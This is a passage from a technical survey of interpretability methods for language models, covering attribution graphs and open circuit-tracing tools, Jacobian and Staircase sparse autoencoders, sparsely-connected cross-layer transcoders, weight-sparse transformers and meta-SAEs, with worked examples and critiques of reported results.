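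Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Each set then adds its own signal, correct or incorrect, to the residual stream. This was the most surprising case, because the researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, and they found no clear evidence that it does. The attribution edges started from much the same "banana" latents for both questions, but different heads carried them. A graph that sums over all the heads can't show this difference. The same heads seem to check sums such as "18+5=23?".

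The method explains attention scores, but an attention pattern depends on how each token's score compares with the others. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the pattern unchanged, so a large contribution at one token matters only if other tokens receive less. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every token, but they still have to look for the important differences by hand.

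A team at Fudan University has since replaced attention too, using sparse attention units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B available online. The graphs contain these units alongside transcoder latents, and users can see which query and key latents did most to determine which token each attention unit attends to.

### Open tools and dictionaries

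Anthropic did not release the CLTs for its own models, but outside researchers can now do similar work on open ones. The most widely used tool is circuit-tracer, an open-source library that participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic built with Decode Research in 2025. It computes and prunes attribution graphs and lets users change latents to test them. At first it supported only PLTs for two small models. As of 2026, the library's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists these dictionaries:

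| Model | Type of dictionary |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | PLTs, and CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLTs, and a CLT with 524,000 latents |
| GPT-OSS 20B | CLT |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | PLTs |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLTs |

The largest models on the list with PLTs are bigger than the largest with a CLT, probably because CLT decoders take up so much memory. The open replications suggest that using PLTs instead is a tolerable compromise. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs had better replacement scores than PLTs even with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically better. Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, reduced the reconstruction error in both models but improved the replacement score only in Llama, and by less than a CLT did.

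Training a CLT has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library used to train one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The training text was only 300 million tokens, but storing its activations would have taken about 20 terabytes without compression, which reduced this to about 4. The paper reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for its CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama. These are higher than the scores for Anthropic's "telephone" graph, but they come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the dictionaries are better.

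The graphs from small open models are often simpler than Haiku's, but still informative. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activates latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin", while other paths lead straight from Dallas to Austin. Researchers at Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 small and returned to the greater-than task, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some latents fired only when the first year ended in a number near 11, and promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

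*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to study whether language models plan words in advance. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as input, using PLTs trained for the purpose.

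## Training for few connections between features

Pruning removes about 99.8% of the edges in an attribution graph, but only after training has fixed the latents and the connections between them. Several methods instead train dictionaries to have few strong connections.

### Few active latents, many connections

A dictionary has sparse activity if few of its latents fire on a token. It has sparse connectivity if each latent depends on few latents in earlier layers. Ordinary SAE training rewards only sparse activity, which does not guarantee sparse connectivity.

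Suppose an MLP passes its input through unchanged, and the input on some token is (4, 2). An SAE on the input has decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its two latents fire at 4 and 2. Here are two possible SAEs for the output, each with encoder vectors equal to its decoder directions:

| Directions of the output latents | Activations | L0 | L1 | Derivatives of each output latent in the two input latents | Sum of their sizes |
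| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4, 2 | 2 | 6 | 1, 0 and 0, 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 4, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, −0.6 | 2.8 |

Both reconstruct (4, 2) exactly with the same L0 and L1, so their ordinary training loss on this token is the same. But each output latent depends on one input latent in the top row and on both in the bottom row. With 32 active latents on each side, a single token could have 1,024 such dependencies.

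A latent can have few connections on each token but many across a corpus. For example, an "animal" latent might depend only on a "cat" latent on one token and only on a "horse" latent on another, but on hundreds of latents in total. Jacobian SAEs reduce the number of strong connections on each token, while sparsely-connected CLTs limit the total number of connections.

### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input **x** and one on its output **y**, and penalise the quantity in the last column of the table. To get from the input latents **f** to the output latents **g**, one decodes **f**, runs the MLP on the result, and encodes the MLP's output. The Jacobian *J* of this function holds the derivative of every output latent with respect to every input latent, and the loss is

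$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{y},\hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial f_j}\right|$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and *k* is the number of latents that each SAE keeps. In the example, *k* is 2, so the penalty is 0.5λ for the top row and 0.7λ for the bottom one. Each decoder direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could shrink the derivatives just by rescaling the latents.

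The full Jacobian is far too large to compute at every training step. For Pythia-70M, each dictionary has 16,384 latents, so the Jacobian has about 268 million entries per token. TopK makes the calculation feasible because only 32 latents are active on each side, and only the 1,024 entries that connect them can be nonzero. As with ReLU, the derivatives of an inactive output latent are zero. On the input side, the function applies TopK to **f** again before decoding, which leaves the activations unchanged but sets the derivatives with respect to inactive latents to zero.

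Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for the remaining entries:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(W_{\text{enc},y}^{\text{active}}\,W_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(\mathbf{z})\big)\;\big(W_1\,W_{\text{dec},x}^{\text{active}}\big)$$

*W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the MLP's two matrices, and φ′(**z**) contains the slopes of its neurons' activation functions on the current input. Computing this takes three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one GPU. A single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 10% to the time needed to train a pair. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites these shortcuts as evidence that a penalty on dependencies is practical for large models, although the largest model in the JSAE experiments had 410 million parameters.

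### Results on Pythia

The experiments covered Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, with 300 million training tokens per pair of SAEs. Jacobian entries between active latents don't have to be exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. JSAEs had far fewer such entries than ordinary SAEs. With λ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. With λ above 1, all the quality measures got worse, almost entirely because of the output SAE. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

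Counting entries above a threshold can mislead, because the count also falls if every entry shrinks by the same factor. If a Jacobian has four entries of 1, halving them all halves both the sum and the largest entry, but setting three to zero reduces the sum to 1 and leaves the largest entry unchanged. In a test on Pythia-70M, the penalty mostly had the second effect. The entries became slightly smaller overall, but measures dominated by the largest ones stayed roughly the same.

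Farnik and colleagues also looked at the pairs of latents with the largest derivatives and found them generally interpretable. In one pair from Pythia-410M, both latents fire on tokens such as "didn", "isn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". Connections like this show the MLP keeping or strengthening an existing feature rather than computing a new one. The researchers consider interpreting the pairs properly a subtle problem and leave it to future work.

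### Larger changes

To check whether the derivatives also predict larger changes, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input latent's activation (the median activation was 2.5) and measured the change in each active output latent. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the change was almost exactly what the derivative predicted. In a smaller sample, 88% of the relationships were linear and another 10% were linear except for a jump to zero. Most of the failed predictions occurred when an output latent was close to this jump and switched off.

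That is much better than gradients did in the two-layer model with the Python latent, but the percentage is for single pairs. Each input latent has up to 32 active output latents, so a failure rate of 2.3% means about 0.7 wrong predictions per intervention. Agreement is also easy for the many pairs where both the derivative and the change are close to zero. And the test leaves out latents that the intervention switched on.

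Those latents can have a large effect. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual streams of consecutive layers in small Pythia models. In 74–89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE selected. In those cases, latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Li then used the derivatives to predict the scores of all latents, including inactive ones, and applied TopK again. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error from 74% of the true change to 12%.

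However, when Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, the more accurate predictions gave a worse estimate of the effect on subject-verb agreement. The latents that switched on and off implied a larger change than the one in the model, so part of what the derivatives miss is a side effect of TopK. This may be less of a problem for JSAEs, because only an MLP separates the two SAEs and the penalty makes the relationships between their latents more linear.

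### The comparison with randomised networks

One objection to JSAEs is that they simplify the autoencoders' computation rather than the model's. Training leaves the MLP unchanged and only finds dictionaries whose latents appear to have few connections through it. With thousands of latents to adjust, training might find such dictionaries for almost any function.

If so, the penalty should work about as well on an MLP that has learned nothing. Farnik and colleagues tested this by training SAEs and JSAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. The Jacobians had fewer large entries in the trained models than in the randomised ones, and the improvement from SAEs to JSAEs was much larger in the trained models. With ordinary SAEs, the difference between trained and randomised models was fairly small. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that ordinary SAEs get similar automatic interpretability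 scores on both, so Jacobian sparsity seems to reflect something that those scores don't measure.

This is reasonable evidence against the strongest version of the objection, but it again relies on counting entries above a threshold. If training only made an MLP's output ten times smaller, a derivative of 0.05 would become 0.005 and fall below the 0.01 threshold. The Jacobian would then look sparser even though its structure was the same. The check for overall shrinkage compared JSAEs with SAEs, so it doesn't rule out this effect when comparing trained models with randomised ones.

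The comparison also can't show that the remaining connections are enough to explain what the model does. A more direct test is to cut the weak connections and see how much the model's predictions change.

### The SCALAR benchmark

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, run this test on pairs of SAEs in four steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each upstream latent affects each downstream one, using integrated gradients on sampled activations, and rank the connections.
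2. Keep only the *n* strongest connections. To compute a downstream latent, set every upstream latent not connected to it to zero, decode the rest, run the part of the model between the SAEs, and encode the result.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the cut version, for values of *n* from 1 up to 262,144.
4. Plot the divergence against *n* and take the area under the curve. This is the absolute score, and lower is better. Dividing it by the number of possible connections gives the relative score.

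The absolute score favours small dictionaries, even densely connected ones, while the relative score favours large ones. For example, a pair with 100 possible connections and an area of 1,000 has a relative score of 10. Adding latents that never fire could raise the possible connections to 400 and lower the score to 2.5 without making any circuit simpler.

The area also weights every value of *n* equally, so circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections make up less than 0.4% of the range. The score therefore depends mostly on circuits far too large for anyone to read.

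Fillingham and colleagues mainly used a toy model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Each TopK SAE had 512 latents. They trained JSAEs around each MLP with 12 penalty strengths and reported the best one for each layer. The JSAEs' scores were 25% lower (better) than the TopK SAEs' in the second layer and 10% lower in the third, but higher in the first and last layers.

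They also computed a version of the score that compares the cut pair with the same SAEs before cutting, which isolates the effect of removing connections. In the third layer, the two versions give very different results:

| Penalty strength (× 10⁻³) | Score against the original model | Score against the uncut SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary TopK) | 157,000 | 103,000 |
| 3.3 | 142,000 | 71,000 |
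| 10 | 403,000 | 9,500 |

At the highest penalty, cutting connections hardly affects the SAEs' output, but the SAEs are a much worse description of the model, as the objection to JSAEs predicts. The moderate penalty improves both scores, so the objection doesn't hold at every setting, though the score measured against the original model improves by only 10%. In the last layer, every penalty tested made both scores worse.

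### Staircase SAEs

The Jacobian penalty is impractical across a whole transformer layer, because attention lets every token affect later ones. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of one attention sublayer in GPT-2 small would take up more than 2 terabytes. Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, lets later layers reuse earlier latents instead of penalizing connections, so a feature that persists through the model doesn't need a new set of latents at each layer.

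All the SAEs share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, divided into equal chunks. The SAE at the first position uses the first chunk, the next uses the first two, and so on. Each position has its own biases, which can switch off latents that aren't useful there. The SAEs become wider with depth, but the extra biases add only about 1.5% to the number of parameters.

After the first position, about 25–45% of the active latents came from the newest chunk and 55–75% from earlier ones. Choosing latents at random would give a similar amount of reuse, because earlier chunks make up half of the dictionary at the second position and 80% at the fifth. The reuse also depends on training the shared latents for all the layers at once. When later layers could not adjust earlier chunks during training, they used almost only their own latents, and reconstruction was worse than with ordinary TopK SAEs.

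The paper reports that Staircase SAEs improve the relative score by about 60% around MLPs and 63% around whole layers. But in adding up the four layers, it treats scores printed in units of 10,000 and 100,000 as if the units were the same. The 8.5% improvement it reports for JSAEs has the same error. Corrected, the totals compare with ordinary TopK SAEs as follows:

| Model and position of the SAEs | Method | Absolute score | Relative score |
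| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy model, around each MLP | JSAE | 1% lower | 1% lower |
| Toy model, around each MLP and its residual connection | Staircase | 3% lower | 52% lower |
| Toy model, around each whole layer | Staircase | 64% higher | 72% lower |
| GPT-2 small, around three MLPs and their residual connections | Staircase | 23% higher | 39% lower |

(The published totals for GPT-2 small use consistent units.)

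Staircase SAEs get better relative scores mostly because the relative score is divided by the number of possible connections. Around an MLP, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair, so its relative score would be 50% lower even if it had the same ablation curve. On GPT-2 small, the improvement was less than 50%, in a test with only three prompts. Around the last whole layer of the toy model, the Staircase score is divided by 20 times as many connections as the TopK score. The absolute score is more relevant to someone who wants a circuit with few connections. On that score, Staircase SAEs are about as good as TopK SAEs around the toy model's MLPs and worse elsewhere.

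Staircase latents are no harder to interpret than TopK latents. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2 small, human judges preferred the TopK latent 348 times, the Staircase latent 342 times, and neither 310 times.

### Sparsely-connected CLTs

In a JSAE pair, weak connections remain, and a strong connection may be strong only on some tokens. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) instead makes each connection either present on all inputs or absent on all inputs. The method trains a cross-layer transcoder and an SAE for the attention output at every layer, along with a binary mask on the virtual weights between them.

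The dictionaries run in two ways. In the ordinary pass, each encoder reads the model's real activations. In the sparse pass, a latent receives only the contributions of the earlier latents to which it is connected:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u}\,(M_{ud}\odot V_{ud})\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_u\Big)$$

Here *u* runs over the dictionaries before *d*, *V* holds the virtual weights, and *M* is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies *V* entry by entry. The formula leaves out biases and the factors for attention and normalisation. The sparse pass still takes its attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model. Every latent also receives the token embeddings directly through unmasked connections.

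A mask entry is 1 when a learned score exceeds a threshold. This step has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth function of the score instead. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \alpha_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the ordinary and sparse passes. The faithfulness term keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one, and the mask term penalises connections. Training on the sparse pass alone would probably be unstable, because errors in early layers would corrupt the input to later ones. It could also produce a network that reconstructs the right activations by a different mechanism. The ordinary pass limits this risk because each dictionary reads real activations and has only one hidden layer.

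In principle, the mask penalty should remove the interference weights found in ordinary CLTs, because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Unlike TWERA, the penalty can keep inhibitory connections, because these affect the reconstruction.

### Results on Pythia-70M

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, using dictionaries of 4,096 latents with 16 active on each token. Reconstruction improved with more connections, but the error stayed high and eventually stopped falling. It would be high even with every connection in place, because the sparse pass has no error terms to correct it and each layer's inaccuracies carry into the next.

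Many latents also died, meaning they stopped firing on any input. The stream has 512 dimensions, so a dictionary with fewer than 12.5% of its latents alive would have fewer usable latents than dimensions. Dictionaries trained in the standard way also had many dead latents, which suggests that the masks were not the main cause. However, even more latents were dead in the sparse pass.

In a run with a median of about 100 connections per living latent, many connections made sense. For example, latents for words like "university" and "faculty" connected, over a few steps, to a latent for the education section of biographies. Other connections were puzzling. A latent that fires on phrases like "three apples" had as one of its strongest inputs a latent that fires on prefixes like "multi-" and "twin-".

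One latent, which fires on capitalised words after "of", had 169 upstream connections, most of them apparently from latents for "of" in different contexts. A single general "of" latent would have been enough, but feature splitting had divided it into narrower ones, and a mask can only select from existing latents. Drori suggests using Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep general latents alongside specific ones.

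This may not be a complete solution. Some later computations depend on whether a word refers to an animal, and others on whether it refers to an elephant. But the direction for "elephant" includes much of the direction for "animal", so if both latents fire at full strength, the reconstruction counts the shared part twice. Training for reconstruction therefore discourages a dictionary from representing both, even when the model uses both.

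Memory is another obstacle. A mask between two dictionaries of 4,096 latents each has about 17 million entries, but with a million latents each it would have a trillion. The number of masks also grows with the square of the number of layers. Drori proposes training without masks at first, then storing entries for only about 1,000 likely connections per latent.

Drori calls the results ambiguous and doubts that they give much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs, though the experiment did not compare the two. Clear gains in interpretability would probably need fewer than 20 connections per latent. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead links latents across layers by training transcoders one at a time, starting from the last layer and working backwards. Each transcoder learns to predict the next layer's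 sparse latents while the later transcoders stay fixed.

### Sparse weights in the model itself

Training a language model whose own weights are mostly zero avoids the objection about simplifying the autoencoders. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such models with dense ones of similar pretraining loss on simple tasks. The smallest circuits that could do the tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only those circuits severely damaged performance, so the models were using them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that single weights often have a clear role in sparse models, but much less often in dense ones.

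These circuits come from models trained to be sparse, and a dense model may do the same tasks differently. To study an existing dense model, the 2025 work trains a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between their activations at each layer. Training requires predictions to stay accurate when some layers come from the dense model and others from the sparse one, which makes it harder for their computations to diverge.

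## Meta-SAEs: decomposing features into finer ones

The number of connections a circuit needs depends partly on which features have latents of their own. In the coloured shapes example, a later latent that responds to anything blue needs one connection if the dictionary has a "blue" latent. If the dictionary instead has a latent for each combination of colour and shape, the later latent needs three connections, from "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle".

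Ordinary SAE training favours the combinations. Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, so that a blue square is (1, 1). Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a blue square | L0 | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One latent for each colour and each shape | 6 | "Blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent for each combination | 9 | "Blue square" at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

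The compound latent does better under either sparsity penalty. Its only drawback is that it takes up space in the dictionary, so larger dictionaries should contain more compounds. A "blue square" latent responds to one recognisable thing, so it is monosemantic, but it can be divided into simpler parts, so it isn't atomic.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) showed this preference in a tiny model. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, like a colour and a shape. The model stored the two features in each pair as opposite directions in a plane. SAEs trained on that plane mostly learned the diagonals, each of which combines a feature from one pair with a feature from the other. Even when 75% of the inputs had only one feature, the SAEs did not reliably find the single features. Commenters objected that the diagonals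 were the main directions of variation in the data, and that nothing in the data marked the researchers' features as the true ones. Anders largely agreed. The objection is weaker for the inputs with one feature, because they lie along the original directions.

### Training on decoder directions

Researchers train a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of a finished SAE, with no text or tokens involved. If **d**<sub>i</sub> is the decoder direction of latent *i*, the meta-SAE computes

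$$\mathbf{m}_i = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(U_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i = U_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{m}_i + \mathbf{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises the average of ‖**d**<sub>i</sub> − **d̂**<sub>i</sub>‖². The entries of **m**<sub>i</sub> are the activations of the meta-latents, which fire on latents, whereas ordinary latents fire on tokens. In the coloured-shapes example, the training set would be the nine compound directions, and six meta-latents with two active at a time could reconstruct them all. The meta-SAE has to be much smaller than the SAE. With an equal number of units, it could simply copy every direction.

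Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, which they had trained on the residual stream before layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each decoder direction. Because there were only 49,152 training examples, they trained it for 2,000 epochs. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the decoder directions share a lot of structure.

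GPT-4o-mini labeled the meta-latents in two steps. It first described each SAE latent from text that activated it. Then, for each meta-latent, it was given the descriptions and top examples of all the latents on which the meta-latent fired, and described what they had in common. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

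This shows that the labels are informative, but the test is fairly easy. The four wrong options came from random latents, so a general idea of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one. Telling Einstein from Edison would be harder. The labels were also partly based on the latent the model had to identify.

### The parts of Einstein

The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, the post that introduced the method, list its six active meta-latents. They also list the most similar latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, trained on the same activations. The two lists below are separate, so entries in the same row don't necessarily correspond:

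| Meta-latents in "Einstein" | Activation | Most similar latents in the small SAE | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
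| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms, especially the Moon, asteroids and spacecraft | 0.30 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

Most of the meta-latents are sensible, but two are odd. One relates to electricity, although Einstein worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics. The researchers note that those subjects come up less often in text, which may be why the meta-SAE has only a broader physics unit. The other relates to the capital E, which is a property of the word "Einstein" rather than the man. This is consistent with absorption, in which a latent for a particular word also carries the direction for its first letter.

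The activations are also small. If the six meta-latent directions were perpendicular and all the vectors had length 1, the six would account for only about 37% of the Einstein direction. The true figure may differ because the directions overlap.

Other latents divide into similar mixtures. A latent for rugby divides into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and terms for activities or processes. A latent for the Android operating system divides into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers call their examples slightly cherry-picked. The most common meta-latent, which fires on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning.

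Meta-latents can also show how a broad latent splits as dictionaries grow. The team trained one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of eight SAEs of different sizes to track this. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking or speaking. In the next larger SAE, it had split into narrower latents that all had this meta-latent, and most had others too. The latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence also had a meta-latent for imperative verbs, and the latent for "let's talk about" also had one for "let's" and "I want to" and another for phrases like "regarding". One latent, for "talking" in phrases like "talking point", inexplicably had a meta-latent for profanity.

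### Moving Tokyo to France

All of this evidence concerns how directions are arranged. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested whether meta-latents affect the model's behaviour by editing GPT-2 small's predictions about cities. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed all four attributes they tested: the model predicted that Tokyo was in France, was in Europe, spoke French and used the euro. They then modified the Tokyo latent by removing some of its meta-latents and adding some from Paris.

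One combination of meta-latent edits changed the language and currency associated with Tokyo but kept its country as Japan and its continent as Asia. It removed the meta-latents for cities, names starting with T, and Japan, and added one for features of Romance-language words. Swapping whole latents could not make such a selective edit.

The labels explain only part of this result. After the edit, the only meta-latent left from Tokyo was one for a type of word ending, yet the model still placed the city in Japan. Either that meta-latent represents more than its label suggests, or the information about the country came from other latents. In another edit, adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" made the model place Tokyo in France. The researchers found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and could produce only four of the 15 possible changes to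 the four attributes. They did not check how the edits affected the model's other predictions.

### What smaller dictionaries miss

Larger dictionaries add information as well as rearranging what smaller ones contain. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. If the smaller SAE already represents a latent's information, adding the latent counts that information twice and makes the reconstruction worse. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information the smaller SAE lacked.

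They compared each latent's effect with its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the small SAE:

| Highest similarity | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| More than 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

For example, the larger SAE has a latent for "make sure". The most similar latent in the small SAE is for words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the small SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The 0.7 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, so novel and reconstruction latents aren't cleanly separate.

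Differences between training runs can't account for most of the novel latents. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size, but 43% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had none in the smaller one. They got similar results from two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using a threshold of 0.4.

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, but they can replace the latents they resemble. Most swaps raised the error a little and lowered L0, as expected if the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, the researchers could move gradually from the smaller SAE to the larger one. Some of the swapped latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were compounds and led to the work on meta-SAEs.

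Bussmann and Leask also combined novel latents from SAEs of several sizes into one dictionary. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these combined dictionaries have many more latents active on each token (about 110 instead of 44 in one comparison), and an ordinary SAE would also reconstruct activations better with a lower sparsity penalty.

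### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues use both methods to argue against the idea that a sufficiently large SAE would find the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The argument about atomicity runs as follows:

1. A canonical unit can't be divided into smaller units.
2. Many decoder directions in a large SAE are approximately sums of a few directions from a much smaller set.
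3. The few directions in each sum usually correspond to recognisable properties of whatever the latent stands for.
4. A latent whose direction is such a sum is made of those properties.
5. So many latents in large SAEs are not atomic, and the dictionary is not canonical.

Small SAEs are not canonical either, because stitching shows that they miss features. If large SAEs contain compound features, no dictionary size avoids both problems.

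The approximation in the second step is rough. The meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, so if the decoder directions have length 1, the remainder typically has a length of about two-thirds. A blue square would leave no remainder, but many people are famous German scientists, so the remainder may be what identifies Einstein. If later layers use it to recall facts about him, the six meta-latents can't fully replace the latent. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues accept that the remainder may be unique to Einstein, though it may also be decomposable.

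A reader of their post suggested that one could train a small, inaccurate meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE by ignoring rare properties. One of the researchers replied that an ideal SAE's latents would have no structure relating them, so there would be nothing for a meta-SAE to find. The 55% is good evidence that the latents of real SAEs do have such structure, but it doesn't show that some directions are parts of others.

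The fourth step is the weakest, because almost any direction can be written as a sum of others. Bussmann and Leask found that a small SAE's latent for weekdays is close to the average of a larger SAE's latents for the individual days. One can describe "Monday" as "weekday" plus something specific to Monday, or "weekday" as a mixture of Monday, Tuesday and the rest. In a similar example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reconstructs the decoder directions of two transcoder latents for "red" from four neurons each, and presents them as evidence that combining individually polysemantic neurons can produce a clear concept. A latent's components therefore don't have to be simpler in meaning than the latent.

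The researchers think meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than SAE latents, but they don't claim that meta-latents are indivisible. A meta-SAE may learn common combinations, just as an SAE does. Showing that an SAE latent has parts doesn't require the parts to be indivisible, but they must be real parts of the model's computation.

Meta-latents closely resemble the latents of a small ordinary SAE. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the most similar ones from small SAEs and retrained its encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports the claim that large SAEs contain combinations of what small ones represent. But stitching shows that small SAEs miss information, so their latents are probably not a complete set of parts. The unexplained 45% may include some of what they miss.

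The two methods still relate latents differently. The researchers linked latents in the large SAE that shared a meta-latent, then made an equal number of links between latents that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only about 29% of the links were the same. One likely difference is that a meta-SAE gives equal weight to every decoder direction, however rarely its latent fires, while an ordinary SAE mostly learns from common features. A meta-SAE also takes less compute to train, but the researchers expect similar results from describing large-SAE latents as sparse sums of small-SAE latents.

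The model may also use the compound as a single unit. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. If later layers use colour and shape separately, an SAE with four compound latents has missed the model's features. But later layers could instead use the same activations to treat blue squares as a category of their own, and an SAE can't distinguish these cases because it is trained only on the activations. A meta-SAE adds no information about the later layers, so it can show that the compound can be divided but not whether the model uses the parts separately. Some circuits might use the compound while others in the same model use its parts.

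I think the argument shows that a readable latent need not be a basic unit, but it doesn't give a general reason to prefer meta-latents. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. When they tested how well a single latent could identify known properties, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, the best size varied by dataset.

### Training an SAE to resist decomposition

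A meta-SAE can also be used during training to discourage compounds. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together, and penalised the SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i-\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of latents, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. With σ² = 1, the penalty before scaling by λ is 0.90 for a direction with a squared error of 0.1 and 0.37 for one with a squared error of 1. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE, with the meta-SAE held fixed, and five for the meta-SAE, with the decoder directions held fixed. The SAE steps move each direction away from its current reconstruction, and the meta-SAE steps then adapt the meta-SAE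 to the new directions.

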